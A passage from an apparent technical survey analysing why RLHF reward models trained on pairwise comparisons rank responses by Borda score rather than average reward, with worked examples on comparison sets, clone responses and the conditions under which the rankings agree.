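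Type B's loss is three times as large as anyone's gain, but after compression it counts slightly less than twice as much, and two types gain for each one that loses. The same thing happens whenever a compromise is compared with a response that one group loves and everyone else finds worthless. Win rates misjudge these cases because the compromise gives many people a small gain and a few people a large loss. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the classic criticism of Borda, that broad but lukewarm acceptability can give bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes the Borda rule as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. If a chatbot's answers seem bland, the aggregation rule may be the cause, even if no annotator asked for blandness.

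One could argue for the medium summary because it is nobody's last choice, while the short one leaves two thirds of people with nothing. But RLHF does not reliably favour it for that reason. If choices were half as sharp ($\eta=0.5$), the medium summary would win only 47.6% of its comparisons with each rival and would come last, even though every annotator's rewards would be unchanged.

Checking the reward model's fit would not reveal the problem, because the model fits perfectly. A score of 0.013 for the medium summary and 0 for the others reproduces all three win rates. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training recovers the win rates exactly whenever some set of Bradley-Terry rewards can represent them. The model's predictions would also match fresh labels, so a developer testing them would not discover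 that the model is wrong about average reward, which nobody measured.

The effect on the trained policy depends on how noisy the annotators' choices are. With $\lambda=0.1$, a fitted score gap of 0.013 multiplies the odds of the medium summary over the short one by only 1.14, whereas training on average reward would divide those odds by 28. With noise-free choices, the medium summary wins two thirds of its comparisons with each rival, the fitted gap is 0.69, and training on the fitted scores multiplies the same odds by about 1,000.

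### The comparison set changes the ranking

Changing the comparison distribution alone can reverse a Borda ranking. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types and three responses.

| Annotator type | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

$y_2$ has a win rate of 0.502 against $y_1$ and 0.520 against $y_3$, while $y_1$ has a win rate of 0.575 against $y_3$. Pairwise majority therefore ranks them $y_2$, $y_1$, $y_3$, which is also their order by average reward. But if every response is equally likely to appear, $y_1$ has a Borda score of 0.524 and $y_2$ only 0.507, so the reward model ranks $y_1$ first.

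Comparing how well $y_1$ and $y_2$ do against each possible opponent shows where the order changes. A response's comparison with itself counts as one half.

| Opponent | Win rate of $y_1$ | Win rate of $y_2$ | Advantage of $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.500 | 0.502 | +0.002 |
| $y_2$ | 0.498 | 0.500 | +0.002 |
| $y_3$ | 0.575 | 0.520 | −0.055 |

The difference between their Borda scores is the average of the last column, weighted by how often each opponent appears. Let $y_3$ make up a share $q$ of the comparison distribution and let the other two split the rest equally. Then, with one more decimal place,

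$$B(y_2)-B(y_1)=0.0021\,(1-q)-0.0545\,q,$$

which is zero at $q\approx 0.037$. If $y_3$ makes up less than about 3.7% of the responses shown to annotators, $y_2$ comes first. Above that share, $y_1$ does.

$y_3$ matters so much because compression in comparisons with it affects $y_2$ more than $y_1$. Measured by average reward, $y_2$ is 1 unit better than $y_3$, while $y_1$ is only 0.5 better. But the advantage of $y_2$ comes from type B's gap of 5, most of which is lost to the flattening of the logistic curve. The gaps between $y_1$ and $y_3$ are only 2 and −1, so they are compressed much less. Comparisons with $y_3$ therefore understate the value of $y_2$ relative to $y_1$, and the comparison distribution determines how often these comparisons occur.

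An opponent can have this effect even if it cannot rank first. If both types rate $y_3$ at 2 instead of 4, its average is less than half that of either rival, but Shirali and colleagues find that adding it still moves $y_1$ ahead of $y_2$. A share of just under 1% is enough here. The ranking also depends on choice sharpness, and with the original ratings and uniform sampling, halving the sharpness restores $y_2$ to first place.

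More data will not remove this dependence, since these calculations already assume unlimited comparisons. The dependence arises only when annotators differ. If everyone has the same rewards, a better response has a higher win rate against every opponent, so any comparison distribution that covers the responses gives the same order. With several annotator types, $y$ ranks above $y'$ under every such distribution only if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Otherwise, some choice of opponents will reverse the order.

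The margins in this example are very thin, so one might suspect that an agreement between majority and average reward would normally protect the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it need not, with a population whose majorities are larger. Choices are noise-free, and the rewards are as follows:

- $a$ is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest;
- $b$ is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, all of whom give $a$ a reward of 0;
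- $c$ is worth 2 to everyone.

The average rewards of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 6, 2.8 and 2. Response $a$ beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, and $b$ beats $c$ with 90%, so pairwise majority again gives the same order as average reward. But under uniform sampling the Borda scores are 0.57 for $a$, 0.60 for $b$ and 0.33 for $c$. The reward model would rank $b$ first because $b$ beats $c$ by a wider margin than $a$ does, even though $a$ has more than twice $b$'s average reward and a majority prefers $a$ to $b$. If $c$ made up less than a quarter of the comparison distribution, with $a$ and $b$ still equally common, $a$ would come first.

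Developers seldom choose the comparison distribution with this in mind. The responses usually come from a language model, so their frequencies reflect what that model tends to write and what the developer filters out. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while in RLHF the model producing the candidates can change during data collection. Two rounds of labelling with the same annotators could therefore favour different answers. Shirali and colleagues also found this sensitivity to the comparison distribution in survey data (see the section on experiments).

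Developers can influence the ranking through their choice of pairs as well as their choice of responses. Pukdee and colleagues show that, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, the Bradley-Terry loss equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y\succ y')\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big)\Big],$$

where the average is over the pairs in the data. When no set of rewards can match every win rate, training gives priority to the pairs that appear most often.

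Suppose a developer uses $y_3$ from the first table as a baseline, and annotators compare $y_1$ and $y_2$ only with it. The model can fit both win rates exactly, with scores of 0.30 for $y_1$, 0.08 for $y_2$ and 0 for the baseline, so it ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$. If annotators had compared only $y_1$ with $y_2$, the model would have ranked $y_2$ higher. Gölz and colleagues prove that when the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, the worst-case loss of average reward from RLHF is unbounded at any fixed choice sharpness.

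### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce the same answer in several versions, with a synonym changed or two sentences swapped. This is a common cause of imbalance in the comparison distribution. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions depends on the sampling process as much as on what people want. Voting theorists call such near-identical candidates clones, and have long known that they can change who wins a Borda election.

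*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three types of annotator. The rewards are logarithms, so the Bradley-Terry odds are simple ratios. An annotator who assigns a reward of $\ln 100$ to one response and $\ln 10$ to another prefers the first by odds of ten to one.

| Annotator type | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (40%) | ln 100 | ln 10 | 0 |
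| Type 2 (30%) | ln 10 | 0 | ln 100 |
| Type 3 (30%) | 0 | ln 100 | ln 10 |

The average rewards are 2.53 for $a$, 2.30 for $b$ and 2.07 for $c$. With one copy of each response, the sums of the win rates, again counting one half for a response against itself, are 1.59, 1.50 and 1.41, so Borda and average reward give the same ranking. Adding an exact copy of $c$ makes each response's win rate against $c$ count twice. Response $a$ wins only 45% of its comparisons with $c$, while $b$ wins 64%, so the sums become 2.04 for $a$, 2.14 for $b$ and 1.91 for each copy of $c$. Borda now ranks $b$ first, while $a$ still has the highest average reward because nobody's rewards have changed.

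The copy raises the share of $c$ in the comparison distribution from a third to a half, and $b$ overtakes $a$ when that share passes about 42%. Because duplicating $c$ helps $b$, finding which answers have many versions will not necessarily show which one benefited. Someone who wanted $b$ to win could add copies of $c$ on purpose. Procaccia and colleagues mention both deliberate manipulation and accidental duplication as reasons to want a more robust method.

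A developer can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to handle because no obvious line separates a paraphrase from a different answer. Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for robustness to approximate clones. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two should receive nearly equal rewards, and adding it should barely change the other rewards. Standard reward learning does not meet this requirement, as the example shows.

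Their solution gives each response a weight according to how much of the space of possible responses it represents. First, an embedding model turns every response into a point. The weight $w(y)$ is the fraction of the space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two weights:

$$L_w(r)=-\sum_{y\neq y'}w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y\succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

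Adding a near-copy of a response mostly takes weight from that response. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with three points at corners of a unit square, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth point is added at $(0.9,1)$, close to the third, it receives a weight of 0.395 and the third point's weight falls to 0.025. The first two weights fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones, provided that each annotator's rewards change gradually across the space.

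They also tested the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. A standard reward model trained on the original data gave descriptions of romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies, descriptions of art scored highest, while the weighted method's scores stayed roughly the same. The problem can therefore occur with neural networks and text as well as in exact formulas, but the researchers constructed both the annotator population and the near-copies. They acknowledge that the experiment does not establish how common near-copies are in practice, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris may be more balanced.

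Halpern and colleagues note that the weights depend on the embedding, the distance measure and the boundaries of the response space, so the developer still has to decide when two answers count as close. An embedding might place two pieces of medical advice close together because they share most of their words, even if one recommends a drug and the other warns against it. A strange answer can also get a large weight just because no other answers are near it. The proof also assumes many comparisons for every pair, but a newly generated response may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first to get more data on each group.

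More importantly for average reward, the weighted method still produces a Borda ranking. It orders responses by their weighted average win rate, $\sum_{y'}w(y')P(y\succ y')$, with the weights replacing the comparison distribution. If $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ in the earlier example each represented a third of the response space, the method would rank $y_1$ first, although $y_2$ has a higher average reward. Standard training gives the same result under uniform sampling.

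Switching to another voting rule offers only partial protection. Instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs are both immune to exact clones. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, while ranked pairs accepts majority victories from largest to smallest and skips any that would create a cycle. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) shows that this immunity does not generally extend to near-copies. In real voting data, however, removing a near-copy often leaves the result unchanged under both rules, and this happens more often when the two candidates are more alike.

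Near-copies cause a different problem when annotators pick the best of several responses. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) studies this with concise answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. IIA stands for independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that adding a third option does not affect the choice between the first two. When annotators see two responses at a time and a large majority prefers GPT-4's, the reward model correctly scores those higher. With four responses per query, the reward model's scores can be badly wrong.

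Suppose 60% of annotators want an informative answer and 40% a concise one, and each query offers three informative answers and one concise answer. The concise answer gets 40% of the choices, while the informative answers split the rest and get 20% each. A model that treats the four as unrelated options will rate the concise answer as twice as attractive as any of the others. Pairwise comparisons avoid this vote splitting, but clones can still distort Borda scores.

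### Borda scores as average percentiles

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove an identity that makes it easier to see what compression, compromise and the comparison set have in common. Take noise-free choices. To compute the Borda score of $y$, we can go through its opponents and ask what share of the population prefers $y$ to each one. We can also go through the types and ask what share of the opponents $y$ beats in each type's eyes. The order of averaging makes no difference, so

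$$B(y)=\sum_k w_k\,F_k(y),$$

where $F_k(y)$ is the share of the comparison distribution that type $k$ ranks below $y$, with ties counting one half. In other words, $F_k(y)$ is the percentile of $y$ among the responses in the data, as type $k$ sees them. Average reward has the same form, with the reward $r_k(y)$ in place of the percentile.

In the population from the first section, type 3's percentiles for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, no matter how strongly it prefers $c$. The Borda score of $c$ is therefore 0.55 × 1/6 + 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.20 × 5/6 = 0.383.

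When there are many responses, percentiles still reflect the size of a reward to some extent, but they do so unevenly. Suppose one type's rewards across the responses follow a bell curve. Raising a response from the mean to one standard deviation above it moves it up 34 percentile points. Raising it from two standard deviations to three moves it up only 2, because few responses lie that far out. A Borda score therefore responds strongly to differences among ordinary responses and hardly at all to differences among very good or very bad ones. With noisy choices, the logistic function smooths the percentile into

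$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(\eta\,(r_k(y)-r_k(y'))\big)\big],$$

which still cannot go below 0 or above 1.

The identity also shows how the comparison set gives some annotators more influence than others. For noise-free choices, the difference between a type's percentiles for two responses is the share of the comparison distribution that it ranks between them, counting half the share of each of the two. In the clone example, types 1 and 2 make up 70% of people and rank $a$ one place above $b$. Type 3 makes up the other 30% and ranks $b$ first, $c$ second and $a$ last, which puts $b$ two places ahead. Weighted by population share, $a$ leads by 0.7 to 0.6. Adding a copy of $c$ puts another response between $b$ and $a$ for type 3 only. Type 3 then ranks $b$ three places ahead, and $b$ leads by 0.9 to 0.7. Duplicating a response gives more influence to annotators who rank it between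 the two contenders, whether or not they feel strongly about the choice.

Percentiles have one advantage over rewards. Multiplying all of a type's rewards by ten leaves its percentiles unchanged, so with noise-free choices nobody gains influence from larger rewards, and the rule does not need a common scale for different people's rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Percentiles limit how far a system can do this, but they also limit the influence of the low-income students in the Pell Grant case, whose extreme rewards reflect whether they can afford college.

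## When the rankings agree

Borda scores, pairwise majorities and average rewards put responses in the same order for many populations, including some whose members disagree a great deal. What matters is how the annotators' rewards depart from the average. For type $k$ and response $y$, define the deviation

$$\varepsilon_k(y)=r_k(y)-\bar r(y),$$

which is how much more the type likes $y$ than the population does on average. A type's reward gap between two responses is then the average gap plus the difference between its two deviations. Most of the conditions below restrict that difference, while others restrict the link function or the spacing of each type's rewards.

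### One curve for every pair

Suppose a single increasing function $G$, with $G(0)=\tfrac12$, gives every win rate from the average gap:

$$P(y\succ y')=G\big(\bar r(y)-\bar r(y')\big).$$

Then all the rules agree. The win rate exceeds one half exactly when $\bar r(y)>\bar r(y')$, so pairwise majority follows the average, and a response's Copeland score is the number of responses with lower averages. The Borda score is

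$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[G(\bar r(y)-\bar r(z))\big],$$

which rises with $\bar r(y)$ under any comparison distribution that covers the responses. $G$ need not be logistic. If it has another shape, the reward model will mispredict some win rates but still rank the responses correctly, because the Borda theorem holds for any win rates.

Identical annotators satisfy the condition with $G(t)=\sigma(\eta t)$. So does any population whose link function is a straight line. Suppose an annotator with a reward gap of $g$ picks the first response with probability $\tfrac12+cg$, where $c$ is small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. Averaging over the types gives $P(y\succ y')=\tfrac12+c\,(\bar r(y)-\bar r(y'))$, and therefore

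$$B(y)=\tfrac12+c\,\big(\bar r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\bar r(z)]\big).$$

If the probability of choosing one response over another is $1/2$ plus $c$ times the reward gap, the Borda score is a positive multiple of average reward plus a constant, so the two rank responses identically. This holds whatever each type of annotator prefers and however common each type is. But real choice probabilities level off as the reward gap grows, so the linear rule fails for large gaps. With $c=0.1$, a gap of 1 gives a 60% chance of choosing the better response, a gap of 5 gives certainty, and larger gaps would give probabilities above 100%.

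The logistic function acts like a straight line if everyone's rewards take the same two values. Let each annotator give every response either 0 (unacceptable) or 1 (acceptable). The only possible gaps are −1, 0 and 1, and the three corresponding points on the logistic curve lie on a line, so

$$P(y\succ y')=\tfrac12+\big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\big(\bar r(y)-\bar r(y')\big).$$

Even if annotators disagree completely about which responses are acceptable, every rule will rank responses by the share of people who accept them. Pass-or-fail judgments, such as whether an answer breaks a content policy, come fairly close to this case, unless some annotators mind a violation much more than others do.

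Siththaranjan and colleagues prove agreement for another kind of population. They assume noise-free choices and deviations that are independent and identically distributed across responses. In other words, a person's deviation on one response tells us nothing about that person's deviation on another, and deviations are equally spread out for every response. A random annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ when $\varepsilon(y')-\varepsilon(y)$ is less than the average gap, so

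$$P(y\succ y')=F\big(\bar r(y)-\bar r(y')\big),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution. Swapping the two draws reverses the sign of their difference, so positive and negative differences are equally likely and $F(0)=\tfrac12$, counting ties as one half. The theorem also requires $F$ to exceed one half at every positive gap, however small. This makes the response with the higher average win head to head, and it does at least as well against every other opponent because $F$ never decreases. With Bradley-Terry choices the extra requirement is unnecessary, since the noise makes the curve strictly increasing.

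The proof uses only differences between deviations, so it doesn't require full independence. It works whenever $\varepsilon(y)-\varepsilon(y')$ has the same distribution for every ordered pair of responses. If some annotators like every response more than others do, their extra reward cancels in the difference.

Even this weaker version fits annotators' errors better than differences in their values. An annotator who misreads one answer may well read the next correctly, but someone who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike others. A controversial answer also splits people more than a bland one. Independence also requires many types. Unless all the deviations are zero, each response has at least two possible deviations, and every combination must occur, so ten responses require at least $2^{10}=1{,}024$ types. The theorem therefore supports the usual reading of RLHF when disagreement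 behaves like noise, but has little bearing on disagreement among a few groups with different interests.

The rankings can differ solely because rewards vary more across people for some responses than for others. Suppose people's deviations from the average rewards are independent and normally distributed, and choices are noise-free. Response $a$ has an average reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 across people. Responses $b$ and $c$ have averages of 0.8 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then $a$ beats $b$ with 52.6% of the vote and $c$ with 62.9%, but $b$ beats $c$ with 87.1%. The Borda points are 1.16 for $a$ and 1.34 for $b$, so the reward model ranks $b$ first. People differ so much about $a$ that its higher average gives it only small majorities.

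Even when the rankings agree, the fitted rewards may have the wrong sizes, which affects the final policy. Aouad and colleagues point out that two reward functions that rank responses the same way have the same best response without a penalty for departing from the reference policy. With a penalty, the two functions can produce different policies. Linear rewards whose vectors point in the same direction are an exception, because adjusting the penalty's strength makes up for the difference in scale.

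### Small reward gaps

Near zero, the logistic function is almost a straight line:

$$\sigma(t)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac{t}{4}-\tfrac{t^3}{48}.$$

Let $g$ be a randomly drawn annotator's reward gap between $y$ and $y'$, with mean $\bar g$. Averaging over annotators gives

$$P(y\succ y')\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,\bar g-\tfrac{\eta^3}{48}\,\mathbb{E}[g^3].$$

If the scaled gaps $\eta g$ are small, the linear term dominates and every rule approximately follows average reward. The first error comes from the cubic term, which has a negative coefficient and so reduces the influence of large gaps disproportionately.

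To see when this matters, let $v$ be the variance of the gaps and $\mu$ their third central moment, the average cubed distance from the mean. The moment $\mu$ is positive when a few people have unusually large positive gaps. Since $\mathbb{E}[g^3]=\bar g^3+3\bar g v+\mu$, the approximation becomes

$$P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12\approx\tfrac{\eta\bar g}{4}\Big(1-\tfrac{\eta^2(\bar g^2+3v)}{12}\Big)-\tfrac{\eta^3\mu}{48}.$$

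For small gaps, spread alone pulls a win rate towards one half but doesn't change which response wins. At this level of approximation, only skewness, through $\mu$, can reverse a majority. Spread can still change a Borda ranking, because annotators may differ more about some pairs than others, which pulls the win rates for those pairs further towards one half.

The previous section's new response raises the reward by 1 for 70% of annotators and lowers it by 4 for the other 30%. Its average gap is −0.5 and its average cubed gap is −18.5. The table compares its exact win rate with the two approximations.

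| Choice sharpness η | Exact win rate | Linear term only | With cubic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.474 | 0.469 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.438 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.375 | 0.760 |

At a sharpness of 0.25, the cubic term accounts for nearly all the error. At a sharpness of 1, the largest scaled gap is 4 and the approximation is too inaccurate to use. The exact win rate crosses one half at a sharpness of about 0.85, and below that the majority agrees with the average reward.

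We can also get a guarantee that doesn't rely on dropping terms. The line $\tfrac12+t/4$ misses $\sigma(t)$ by at most $|t|^3/48$, for any $t$. Suppose each type's rewards lie within a range of width $M$. Then pairwise majority and Borda both order two responses correctly whenever their average rewards differ by more than

$$\frac{\eta^2M^3}{12}.$$

For majority, this follows from comparing the linear approximation's largest possible error, $(\eta M)^3/48$, with the linear term. For Borda, we compare the two responses' win rates against the same opponent. The approximation's error grows faster the further $t$ is from zero. Between two scaled gaps that differ by at most $\eta M$ and are each at most $\eta M$ in magnitude, the error therefore changes by at most $(\eta M)^3/48$, which gives the same threshold.

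With rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold is about 0.02 at a sharpness of 0.5, 0.08 at 1 and 0.75 at 3. Above a sharpness of about 3.5, the guarantee never applies, because the threshold exceeds 1 and two average rewards can differ by at most 1.

Real annotators' preferences seem too strong for the small-gap case to apply. If two people choose the first response in a pair with probabilities $p$ and $q$, they agree with probability $\tfrac12+2(p-\tfrac12)(q-\tfrac12)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when no scaled gap exceeds 1, both probabilities lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so two people can agree on at most 61% of pairs. The labelers in Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT project agreed on 72.6%, so under the same model some of their scaled gaps must have been above 1.6.

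Small gaps would also make data collection expensive. A scaled average gap of 0.1 gives a win rate of about 52.5%, and a developer would need roughly 1,600 labels on that one pair to put the win rate two standard errors above 50%.

### Equally spaced rewards

Borda matches the average for quite different reasons when choices are noise-free, all responses are equally likely to appear, and each type's rewards go up in equal steps. Let every type use the same step $s$, and let $n_k(y)$ be the number of responses that type $k$ ranks below $y$. Then $r_k(y)=a_k+s\,n_k(y)$, where $a_k$ is the type's lowest reward, and

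$$\bar r(y)=\sum_k w_k a_k+s\sum_k w_k n_k(y).$$

The last sum is $y$'s number of Borda points, so average reward is $s$ times that number plus a constant. Pairwise majority may still give a different ranking, as in the altered table in the first section, where it ranked $a$ first although $b$ had the highest average.

Equal spacing depends on the list of responses as well as on the people. If we remove $b$ from that table, type 1's two remaining rewards are 2 apart, while type 2's are 1 apart. Borda then chooses $a$, which also has the higher average reward (1.10 against 0.65 for $c$), so the two rankings still agree here, but this is no longer guaranteed. Under a non-uniform comparison distribution, each type's rewards would have to rise in proportion to its percentiles, which is even harder to justify.

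In a large population, individual annotators can depart from equal spacing as long as the departures average out. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) studies how well voting rules maximise total utility in large electorates. In one of his models, each voter has a fixed ranking of $N$ options. The voter's utilities are $N$ independent draws from a common distribution, assigned in order so that the favourite gets the largest. They are then all multiplied by a random intensity that differs between voters.

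When there are many voters, an option's average utility is close to the average we get by replacing each voter's utility with the expected utility for the place where that voter ranked it. The best rule is therefore a scoring rule, which awards fixed points for each place. With three options and a symmetric utility distribution, the average utility of second place is exactly halfway between those of first and last, so the best scoring rule is Borda's. This result confirmed a conjecture that Apesteguia and colleagues made in 2011 based on simulations. Pivato traces using simulations to estimate the total utility of voting rules back to Bordley (1983) and Merrill (1984). *Optimal Social Choice Functions* also finds that scoring rules are important when the aim is to maximise expected welfare from rankings alone.

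With four or more options, the best scoring rule depends on how utilities are distributed. If they are uniformly distributed, the expected values are evenly spaced for any number of options, and Borda is again best. If they follow a bell curve, the top and bottom ranks should get more weight. For seven options, Pivato gives the following scores, rescaled to run from 1 to −1.

| Place | Best score for normal utilities | Borda score |
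|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 3rd | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 4th | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scores for the lower three places mirror those for the upper three. With normally distributed utilities, moving from second place to first is worth 0.44 and moving from fourth to third is worth 0.26, while Borda gives 0.33 for either. A developer with anonymous comparisons couldn't switch to the better scores anyway, because Borda is the only scoring rule that can be computed from win rates alone.

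The model allows any mixture of rankings, but it makes the demanding assumption that the strength of a voter's preferences is independent of their ranking, so people who put $c$ first do not, as a group, care more than people who put $a$ first. This is believable for matters of taste, such as whether an answer should use bullet points. It fails in the Pell Grant case, where the students who rank the grant information first also have the most to gain from it.

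Even when intensity is independent of ranking, the differences average out only over many people. Pivato gives a bound for a planner who knows everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 but not how to compare intensities between people. If intensities have a mean and variance of 1, the planner needs more than 16,000 people to be guaranteed to come within 0.1 of the best average with 95% probability. The bound is probably much too cautious, but InstructGPT had only about 40 contractors, and collecting more comparisons from the same 40 would not help.

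Pivato also considers voters who sort options into "good enough" and "bad". Utilities are independent draws from one distribution for good options and another for bad ones, and intensity is again independent of the sorting. He shows that under these assumptions approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find good enough, comes close to maximising total utility. Pairwise rules also work, because a good option always beats a bad one and two options in the same group are equally likely to win, so the win rate is one half plus half the difference in approval. This extends the earlier case of 0-or-1 rewards to people who have preferences among acceptable answers.

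### Symmetric disagreement

Pairwise majority gives the same ranking as average reward when annotators' deviations from the average are jointly symmetric, meaning that every pattern of deviations across the responses is as common as its exact opposite. For example, if one group likes $a$ by 3 more than average and $b$ by 1 less, an equally large group must like $a$ by 3 less and $b$ by 1 more. This condition allows strong and persistent disagreements between annotators.

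The proof follows Aouad and colleagues. Take two responses and let $\Delta=\varepsilon(y)-\varepsilon(y')$ for a random annotator. Joint symmetry makes $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ equally likely. If the average gap were $t$, the win rate of $y$ would be

$$h(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\eta(t+\Delta))\big].$$

The function $h(t)$ increases with $t$. At $t=0$, pairing each $\Delta$ with its opposite gives $\sigma(\eta\Delta)+\sigma(-\eta\Delta)=1$, so $h(0)=\tfrac12$. Hence $y$ wins a majority exactly when its average reward is higher than the other response's. The majority relation therefore has no cycles, and Copeland scores rank responses in the same order as average reward.

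This curve $h$ may differ from pair to pair, since $\Delta$ may be widely spread for one pair and concentrated for another. Majority depends only on the sign of $h-\tfrac12$, so these differences don't affect it. Borda adds up win rates from different curves, so the sums can be in the wrong order.

Suppose annotators compare four answers that differ only in length. Each annotator has an ideal length, and these ideals are normally distributed with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100. An answer's reward is minus the squared difference between its length and the annotator's ideal, measured in hundreds of words, and annotators always choose the answer with the higher reward. The reward gap between any two answers is a linear function of the ideal length, so its distribution is symmetric.

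| Length in words | Average reward | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| 310 | −1.01 | 1.80 |
| 250 | −1.25 | 1.86 |
| 240 | −1.36 | 1.43 |
| 230 | −1.49 | 0.91 |

The 310-word answer has the highest average reward and beats each of the others head to head, but the 250-word answer has more Borda points. About 71% of annotators prefer the 250-word answer to the 240-word one, although its average reward is only 0.11 higher. The 310-word answer's average is 0.35 higher than the 240-word answer's, but only 60% of annotators prefer it. Each annotator rates answers of similar length nearly the same, so even a slight average advantage wins a clear majority. The 250-word answer gains Borda points this way because two of its rivals are close to it in length.

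Two equally common types always satisfy joint symmetry, because their deviations on each response must average to zero, which makes one type's pattern the exact opposite of the other's. This is why majority agreed with the average in the previous section's two-type example while Borda did not. The result holds however different the two types are, but it depends on noise. If one type gains 5 from a response and the other loses 1, the response wins 63% of comparisons at a sharpness of 1 and 50.002% at a sharpness of 10. With noise-free choices it ties, so majority no longer contradicts the average but gives no usable information about it.

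Aouad and colleagues prove that ordinary reward learning remains biased under symmetry, using the example of two equal groups who differ about accuracy and length. They also identify a further restriction that removes the bias for linear rewards when features are normally distributed, uncorrelated and of equal variance. Each annotator's deviation from the average reward vector can be split into a part parallel to that vector and a part perpendicular to it. The restriction is that, among annotators with the same parallel part, every perpendicular part must be as common as its opposite.

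The restriction works because, with these features, an annotator's weight in the fit depends only on the length of their reward vector. Reversing the perpendicular part doesn't change the length, so two annotators who differ only in that reversal get equal weights and their perpendicular parts cancel. The fitted vector must then lie along the average vector, and joint symmetry ensures that it doesn't point backwards. In the accuracy and length example, the people who care most about accuracy also dislike long answers, so the perpendicular parts don't cancel. Aouad and colleagues regard the restriction as stringent, and correlations of this kind are surely common.

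The proof by Aouad and colleagues requires the difference between deviations to be symmetric, although they state their general assumption as symmetry for each response separately. The following example, with three equally common types, shows that the distinction matters.

| Annotator type | Deviation on first response | Deviation on second response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
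| Type 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Type 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Each response has symmetric deviations of −1, 0 and 1, yet two thirds of people prefer the first response when the average rewards are equal. Raising the second response's reward by 0.1 for everyone gives it the higher average, but the first still wins two thirds of noise-free comparisons and 51% of comparisons at a sharpness of 1. Aouad and colleagues rule out examples like this in their linear setting by requiring the whole reward vector to be symmetric. They use the result to justify a different training loss, discussed in the next section.

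### Means and medians in large electorates

Joint symmetry is sufficient, but not necessary, for the majority ranking to match the ranking by average reward. With noise-free choices, a majority prefers $y$ to $y'$ when the median reward gap is positive, while $y$ has the higher average when the mean gap is positive. Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, calls a population "reasonable" if the mean and median have the same sign for every pair of options. The majority order is then the order by average utility, so a Condorcet winner exists, and every voting rule that always elects Condorcet winners maximises total utility.

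The rankings must agree if the mean gap is larger in absolute value than the standard deviation of the gaps. A mean and a median are never more than one standard deviation apart, so the median gap must then have the same sign as the mean. This test is sufficient but not necessary. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of customers lose 1 from a reply about the grant and 20% gain 6, so the mean gap is 0.4, the median is −1 and the standard deviation is 2.8. The mean is far too small to pass the test, and the majority does get the answer wrong.

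Pivato shows that large populations are very likely to be reasonable if voters' utilities are independent draws from a multivariate normal distribution with a different mean for each option. The gap between two options' utilities is then normally distributed, so its mean and median are equal, and only sampling error can give the voters' mean and median gaps opposite signs. In his example, which assumes values for two constants that depend on the distribution, 10,000 voters choosing among seven options form a reasonable population with probability at least 97.5%. He proves similar results for voters with ideal points in a space of policies. The ideal answer lengths above are a one-dimensional version of this model.

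Economists also often model people's tastes with normal distributions. Aouad and colleagues cite this practice to support their symmetry assumption, but a model's popularity is weak evidence that annotators fit it. A normal distribution is plausible when a preference reflects many small influences, as when reading speed, habit and patience affect how long an answer someone prefers. A single fact that sharply divides people into groups of unequal size will produce skewed gaps. Family income does this in the Pell Grant case, and so might an allergy, a disability or membership in a group that an answer insults.

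Majority rule also maximises total utility if everyone has the same amount at stake. When each person gains or loses 1 from a choice between two options, the average gain is the share of winners minus the share of losers, which is positive when winners are the majority. Rae (1969) and Taylor (1969) began the formal study of this case. They showed that if voters' utilities are independent draws of 0 or 1, simple majority gives the highest expected total among all rules that treat voters alike.

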